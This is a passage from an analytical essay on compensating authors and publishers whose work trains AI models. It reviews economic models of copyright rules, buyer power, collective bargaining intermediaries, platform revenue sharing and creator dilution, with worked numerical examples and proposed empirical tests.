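| 1 million | $500 | 42% |
| 10 million | $50 | 4% |
| 100 million | $5 | 0.4% |

Many authors earn about that little. *What the 2025 indie author income survey actually says* (Breed) summarises a survey of 1,346 self-published authors, of whom 44% earned $100 a month or less and 8% earned more than $10,000. Breed warns that the authors chose to take part, and that the figures don't show how many books they had published or what they had spent to earn the money. Even the $500 would hardly matter to an author earning $10,000 a month.

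The result depends mostly on what counts as a work. One million works is about twice the number of books in the Anthropic settlement, but the web is far larger. If each of the roughly two billion web pages that Common Crawl collects in a month counted as a work, each would earn 25 cents a year. The radio blogger's 200 posts would bring in $50. A local newspaper with an archive of 100,000 articles would get $25,000, less than most reporters' salaries. Payments from other developers or a higher rate would increase these sums, but 1% of one company's revenue, shared equally across the whole web, would not pay for much reporting.

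### Paying for the next work

We can't tell from an average payment whether anybody has a reason to write more. An author who gets $3,000 from the Anthropic settlement gets it whether or not they ever write again. The money may buy the author a few weeks to write, but it doesn't reward them for doing so.

The timing of payments also affects the incentive to write. Suppose a fund has $500 million a year to spend on a dataset of 100 million works, and 5 million new works replace old ones each year. The fund could pay $5 a year for every work, or $100 once for each new one. If works stay in the dataset for 20 years, a new book earns $100 either way. But to an author who could earn 10% a year on the money elsewhere, 20 annual payments of $5 are worth only about $43 today, and few authors would count on the fund lasting that long. Paying on publication therefore gives a stronger incentive for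 the same annual cost. However, it gives nothing to the people who wrote the older works, who may have the better claim in fairness.

Any fixed fund would also have to be split among a growing number of works. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿's *AI生成的书卖不动，却让人类作者更穷了* (2026) describes a Columbia University study of 14,419 self-published genre novels on Amazon. Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, the number of books grew 38.3-fold, while their total quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so average revenue per book fell by about 77%. The researchers call this dilution and stress that they found a correlation, not proof of a cause. Some of the fall may come from the sample, which starts in 2023 and so contained only new releases at first but many older books later. But books with no detectable AI text also earned less on average than two years before, so poor sales of AI novels can't fully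 explain the fall.

Dilution would be worse in a fixed fund that pays every work equally, because each new work would reduce the payment to the others, whereas a new novel on Amazon may attract new buyers. 爱范儿 gives the example of Coral Hart, a romance author who has published 216 novels under 21 pen names and used AI for the last 120. At $50 per work each year, those 120 novels would earn $6,000, while a single novel that took its author two years to write would earn $50.

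The fund could exclude machine-written books, but detectors make mistakes and people can edit text to evade them. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, looks for a payment scheme that works without a detector. In this model, creators on a platform either make something themselves, at a cost, or generate it for free. Each work's income depends on how crowded its subject is:

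Income from a work = creator's share of revenue × (subject's share of readers ÷ subject's share of works)^a

The exponent a is between 0 and 1. If it is ½, a work on a subject with four times its fair share of readers earns twice as much as one on a subject where readers and works are in balance, and a work on a subject with four times its fair share of works earns half as much. No model generates every kind of content in the proportions that readers want, so AI produces too much on some subjects and too little on others. Chaimanowong argues that the platform can gain by sharing part of its revenue with some creators according to the economic value of what they publish, however they made it, because this encourages people to make valuable things by hand.

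This model assumes that people who use AI can't choose their subject, which is its weak point. In reality, anyone who notices that few people write about valve radios can ask a chatbot for 50 articles on them. Payment based on readership would also do little to support reports on a town council, which few people read.

### When negotiation is possible, and when it isn't

In *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) compares the effects of different copyright rules on both writing and AI. He assumes that a copyright owner decides how much to invest in a work's quality before knowing how much AI will hurt sales. Training on the work makes it cheaper for an AI developer to improve its model. But some users of the AI product can then get the work's content without buying the work, which Gans calls leakage.

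If the owner and the developer can negotiate, full copyright does better than no copyright. Under either rule, they agree to use the work for training whenever their joint gain is positive, so copyright changes only the price. An owner who can refuse gets more money and, expecting this, invests more. For example, suppose the owner loses 20% of demand to leakage and training on the work is moderately useful (γ = 0.5 in Gans's notation). Gans's formulas then give a quality of 0.2 without copyright and 0.35 with it. The AI product also improves, because it learns from better material.

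Negotiation may be impossible when a developer trains on millions of works. Full copyright then keeps all of them out of the dataset, while no copyright lets them all in and leaves the owners to bear the leakage. Under Gans's formulas, no copyright is better for society if:

γ > ρ² ÷ (2 × (1 − ρ))

Here γ measures how much the works reduce the cost of training, and ρ is the average chance that someone with the AI product can get a work's content without buying it. Training on the works must therefore improve the AI product by more than ρ² ÷ 8. This minimum is 0.5% if ρ is 20%, about 3% if ρ is 50%, and 8% if ρ is 80%.

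These thresholds are low for two reasons. Gans counts it as a benefit when people who wouldn't have paid for a work get its content from AI. The formulas also make the AI product worth eight times as much to society as all the written works under full copyright. The thresholds are illustrations of the trade-off, not estimates.

Gans prefers a third rule, under which developers may train on everything and owners who turn out to have lost more than a set amount can claim their lost profits. If the set amount is zero and the developer can afford the claims, owners have as much reason to invest as under full copyright, and the developer can still train on every work. The radio blogger would get nothing but, having lost no readers, would have as much incentive to write as before.

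Gans acknowledges that calculating damages would cost money. A more serious difficulty is that each owner in the model has a separate group of readers and can lose them only through leakage of that owner's work. If damages covered only leakage, a travel blog couldn't claim for readers lost to answers built from other sites. If damages covered all lost readers, they would also compensate owners for ordinary competition.

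Gans treats negotiation as possible for products that draw on particular, identifiable texts, as retrieval does. Gans's model therefore supports strong rights over retrieval, but payment after the event for training. Collective licences weaken the case for payment after the event, because a developer that can license millions of works in one contract doesn't have to choose between taking everything and using nothing.

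### A buyer with too much power

Strong rights may not produce good pay if a writer has only one important customer. In the model from Dai and colleagues, a single developer offers each creator a price per unit of effort, and the creators decide how hard to work. The developer earns more when its language model's answers are more accurate.

Suppose each day a reporter spends on an investigation adds $1,000 to the developer's income. The first day costs the reporter little, but each further day costs more because the reporter has to give up better-paid work. If d days cost the reporter $50 × d² in total, the tenth day costs just under $1,000, and the best length for the investigation is ten days.

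At $1,000 a day, the developer would get those ten days but make no profit. At $500, the reporter works five days and the developer keeps $500 from each, for a profit of $2,500. At $600, the developer would get a sixth day but pay $100 more for each of the first five, so its profit would fall to $2,400. It therefore offers $500 and gets half the reporting that would be worth doing, even though the reporter owns all the rights and both sides sign willingly.

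Dai and colleagues find that this shortfall is largest for the most original creators. If a creator's work has almost nothing in common with anyone else's, effort falls to about 50% of the best level, as in the example. In a large market where all creators follow the same trends, it falls only to about 79%. The first report of an event is very useful to the developer, but the hundredth is nearly worthless, so even the best outcome requires little work from each of 100 similar reporters. The developer can't cut that work much further without losing something it needs.

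Dai and colleagues call this the originality penalty. Original creators fall further short of the effort that would be worthwhile than imitators do, although their price per unit of effort is no lower. A few very repetitive creators may even put in more effort than is worthwhile, because the developer uses their work to make up for what it didn't buy from others.

The paper's economic model probably overstates how much writers depend on developers. It assumes that creators have no readers, so they stop working if the developer pays nothing. The paper's result that free training destroys the incentive to create follows from that assumption rather than from evidence. A newspaper with subscribers would still do some investigative reporting. Owners can also sell the same text to several large developers, which raises their total pay, although each developer still has a reason to offer too little.

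The model's timing also doesn't match many current deals. In the model, the developer announces a price before the reporter decides how long to work. But a licence for an archive pays for work that is already finished, so a low price can discourage only future work.

### When everyone writes with the same model

A good language model may also damage its own supply of training text. Dai and colleagues extend their model over time and divide creators into innovators, who work independently, and ordinary creators, who use AI tools. As the AI improves, ordinary creators rely on it more, so their work becomes more alike and carries more of the AI's biases. Old text also gradually loses its value, so the developer must keep buying new text.

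The developer is assumed to pay everyone the same price, because it can't easily tell original text from repetitive text. Once ordinary text has become almost worthless to it, the price can't rise above this limit:

Highest price = value of original work ÷ (1 + ordinary creators per innovator)

If there are nine ordinary creators for each innovator, only a tenth of what the developer buys is useful, so it will pay at most a tenth of what original work is worth. With 99 for each innovator, it will pay at most a hundredth. Innovators with better opportunities elsewhere leave. Normally, scarcity would raise the price and bring them back, but here the price stays low because most of the extra money would go to ordinary creators, whose work the developer doesn't need.

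If all the innovators leave, the AI's accuracy approaches a ceiling, no matter how much ordinary text it learns from. With the other quantities in the formula set to 1, the ceiling is 1 if ordinary creators ignore the AI. It falls to about 0.62 if their shared bias grows one for one with the AI's accuracy, and to 0.5 if it grows twice as fast. Dai and colleagues call this the curse of precision. It differs from model collapse, in which a model trained repeatedly on its own output loses variety. Here the developer keeps getting new text from people, but they have all consulted the same AI.

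This risk is plausible, but the argument for it depends heavily on the uniform price. Dai and colleagues say that innovators wouldn't leave if the developer could pay them more. Developers already pay different sources very different prices. A developer can tell a major newspaper from a site full of generated articles, but it is much less likely to notice that one obscure blogger tests radios and another asks a chatbot about them. The curse is therefore a bigger threat to small independent writers.

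The model also assumes that the developer cares only about immediate profit. A company that expected to need good reporting in five years might pay extra for it now, unless it thought its rivals would use the same reporting for free.

### An agent that bargains for everyone

Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that negotiates with the developer for all the creators. It resembles a collective licensing body, but its main purpose is to stop the developer from setting prices alone, rather than to make paperwork cheaper.

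In the reporting example, the intermediary can set the price of each extra day at its full value, $1,000, so that the reporter works ten days. That would leave the developer with no profit, so the intermediary also returns a fixed sum to the developer. The investigation is worth $10,000 and costs the reporter $5,000, which leaves a gain of $5,000 to divide. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, each gains $2,500, so the reporter receives $10,000 for the ten days minus a fixed $2,500.

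| | Developer sets the price | Intermediary negotiates |
|---|---|---|
| Days of reporting | 5 | 10 |
| Payment to the reporter | $2,500 | $7,500 |
| Reporter's gain after costs | $1,250 | $2,500 |
| Developer's profit | $2,500 | $2,500 |

The reporter gains twice as much and the developer loses nothing. The fixed sum doesn't weaken the incentive, because it stays the same whether the reporter works nine days or ten. With many creators, the intermediary would divide their joint gain using a method related to the Shapley value, so that original work would earn more than repetitive work.

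The scheme requires the intermediary to know how original each creator is, what their work costs them and what they could earn elsewhere. Dai and colleagues state this assumption openly and don't present the scheme as a finished policy. Real collectives know far less. A society that pays by word or citation count can bargain for a larger total, but it can't tell which writer needs another $500 to finish an investigation. Creators would also have an incentive to exaggerate their costs.

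Pricing may get harder over time. At present, an intermediary can use what readers pay for a newspaper as a guide. If most people eventually get the newspaper's reporting through AI products, there will be no separate price to compare with. The intermediary would also probably need an exemption from competition law, and somebody would have to decide whether creators must join.

### Higher income and fewer customers

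Payment can also change what a platform does with creators' own work. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform like Shutterstock, which sells people's pictures alongside pictures from an AI trained on them. The same reasoning could apply to a platform that sells stories or articles.

The model has two creators, one better than the other. The platform sets one price for both creators' work and another for AI output. Staying on the platform costs each creator something, and a creator who leaves takes their work out of the training data, which makes the AI worse. Before these costs, the creators' incomes are:

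- Without payment for training: s × own sales × price
- With payment for training: s × (own sales × price + AI sales × AI price ÷ number of contributors)

Here s is the creators' share of revenue, and sales are counted in customers. The table applies the paper's formulas to one of its examples, scaled to 1,000 customers and prices in dollars, with s set at 30%.

| | No payment for training | Payment for training |
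|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' work | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of AI output | $55 | $55 |
| Weaker creator's customers | 49 | 0 |
| Better creator's customers | 349 | 75 |
| AI customers | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income | $516 | $7,631 |
| Better creator's income | $3,675 | $9,038 |
| Platform's profit | $42,892 | $38,894 |

Staying on the platform costs the weaker creator $516. If the platform doesn't pay for training, it must ensure that this creator sells enough to cover that cost, or it will lose their data. So it keeps the price of creators' work low and accepts that some customers will choose that work over AI output. If it does pay for training, the weaker creator will stay without selling anything. The platform can then raise the price of creators' work to $62.50 and steer nearly all customers to the AI, although the AI is no better or cheaper than before.

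Both creators end up much better off, and so does society as a whole by the paper's measure. Customers are worse off, as the total they would have been willing to pay beyond the price falls from about $6,200 to about $280. The platform also loses in this example, so it would pay creators only if the law required it. If creators' costs were high enough, it would choose to pay, because keeping creators through sales would then be too expensive.

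As the AI improves, the creators' sales stay the same if they aren't paid for training, because the platform still needs to keep the creators. If they are paid, the AI eventually serves every customer, and both creators earn only their share of its revenue.

The result holds when Luo and colleagues change several assumptions. If payment depends on quality, the weaker creator gets about $2,080 less and the better one $2,080 more, but prices and sales stay the same. If customers need a lot of effort to get what they want from the AI, the weaker creator's sales can return. If the weaker creator's work hardly improves the AI, payment by contribution may be too little to keep them on the platform, but an equal split would still keep them there.

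Whether this would keep people creating depends on why they create. A photographer who sells stock pictures to pay the rent might gladly take $7,631 and no customers, but a columnist might not, because a column is meant to be read. The model can't show whether either would go on producing new work, since it fixes the quality of what each creator offers and doesn't include new production, and Luo and colleagues leave the question open. Under an equal split, creators would be tempted to supply the cheapest work that still qualified.

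### Why everyone might agree to a bad deal

A platform can also offer creators a share of its AI revenue and let them decide whether to contribute their work. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, study when every creator would choose to contribute. In their model, readers divide their attention between the creators and the platform's AI in proportion to quality, and the AI's quality depends on the work that creators contribute. The platform shares a fixed percentage of the AI's revenue among contributors in proportion to the quality of what they provide.

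A creator should contribute if the percentage on offer is higher than this threshold:

Threshold = own quality ÷ (total quality of all creators + e × quality that the others have contributed)

The number e measures how efficiently the AI uses the work contributed to it. Contributing part of one's work is never better than both contributing all of it and contributing none. The best creators have the highest thresholds because their work would strengthen a competitor the most.

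Suppose four creators have qualities of 5, 2, 2 and 1, and e is 1. If nobody has contributed yet, their thresholds are 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%. The platform offers 19%. The weakest creator accepts, which lowers the middle two creators' thresholds to about 18%, so they accept too. The best creator's threshold is now about 33%, so the platform would have to offer more than that for all four to contribute.

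The next table shows what happens if it offers 34% and readers' attention is worth $100 in total, with the creators' qualities held fixed.

| Creator's quality | Income if nobody contributes | Income if everybody contributes | Income if only this creator refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $50 | $33.50 | $33.33 |
| 2 (each of two) | $20 | $13.40 | $11.11 |
| 1 | $10 | $6.70 | $5.26 |

Each creator does better by contributing than by being the only one to refuse, but when they all contribute, they all earn a third less than if nobody did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. So even if most creators join a revenue-sharing scheme, it may not benefit them. They would do better to refuse together until the platform made a better offer, which is another argument for collective bargaining.

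The size of the loss comes partly from the assumption that the AI attracts no new readers to the platform. Under that assumption, the AI can only take attention from creators, so they must lose as a group unless the platform gives them all of the AI's revenue. If a good AI service brought in many new subscribers, everybody could gain. Creators in the model also choose the quality of their work, and everyone contributing is a stable outcome only if no creator would gain by changing both their quality and their decision to contribute. Meeting the thresholds in the example is necessary for that stability but not always sufficient.

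### Chatbots that writers can't leave

In Luo and colleagues' platform model, when creators aren't paid for training, their threat to leave protects their sales. A photographer could make that threat to Shutterstock by offering to take their pictures elsewhere. Novelists never had this protection against a general chatbot like ChatGPT, because they can't take their novels out of it and OpenAI doesn't sell the novels or set their prices. Paying novelists for training therefore couldn't remove the protection, so governments considering a levy on such chatbots needn't worry much about this effect.

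Retrieval is different because a website can withdraw. If Google paid publishers enough to stay in its AI Overviews, they might accept even if the Overviews sent them hardly any readers, and Google could then write longer answers with fewer links. Publishers' incomes might rise while their audiences disappeared. No study has shown this happening, but the incentives are similar. They would be even closer for a company like Amazon, which sells books and develops AI.

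The thresholds from Keinan and Ben-Porat also make sense for a general chatbot, provided developers need permission. Withholding the radio blog wouldn't weaken the chatbot, so the blogger might as well accept any payment worth the trouble of signing up. The owner of a unique archive should hold out for more. But where developers can train without permission, neither owner can withhold their work, so it doesn't matter whether they would agree.

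Buyer power is a problem wherever a few companies buy most of the text, whether or not creators can leave. It might be worse for general chatbots than for stock-photo sites, since a contributor dissatisfied with one site can move to another. The originality penalty is harder to apply, because it requires a developer that can observe quality and pay for it before the work exists. Commissioned training material, such as expert answers to difficult questions, fits that description fairly well, but novels and blog posts don't.

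### What could test these predictions

The most useful evidence would be what people write after they get paid. For example, researchers could take authors who just met the Anthropic settlement's registration deadline and authors who just missed it, and compare how much each group publishes over the next few years. This would show whether a single payment gives people more time to write, but not whether they would write more if they were paid for new work.

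An experiment could test whether payment makes people write more. A collective with many small members could choose 1,000 of 2,000 bloggers at random and offer them $20 for each new post that met a basic standard. If each paid blogger published four posts a month, a year of payments would cost $960,000, or about 0.2% of the $500 million fund. If the paid group wrote no more than the others, a levy that promised 25 cents a page would be very unlikely to work.

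Google could run a similar test on its pilot by choosing at random which eligible publishers join next. Researchers could use Shutterstock's records to test the prediction from Luo and colleagues. They would need the prices and sales of contributors' pictures before and after the company began sharing AI income, and the same figures from a site that didn't share it. Higher total income and lower sales for contributors would fit the model only if the price of their pictures also rose compared with the other site.

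Researchers could test for a curse of precision by tracking whether writers who use the same AI tools produce more similar work over time, and whether the most distinctive writers stop publishing first. They would need to compare facts and ideas, since two people can paraphrase the same chatbot answer differently. They would also need developers to disclose whom they pay and how much, which most contracts keep secret.

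Each of these studies would need to measure more than the number of articles, because a newspaper paid by the article could split one council report into five. It would be better to record how many council meetings its reporters attended, or how many radios a reviewer took apart.
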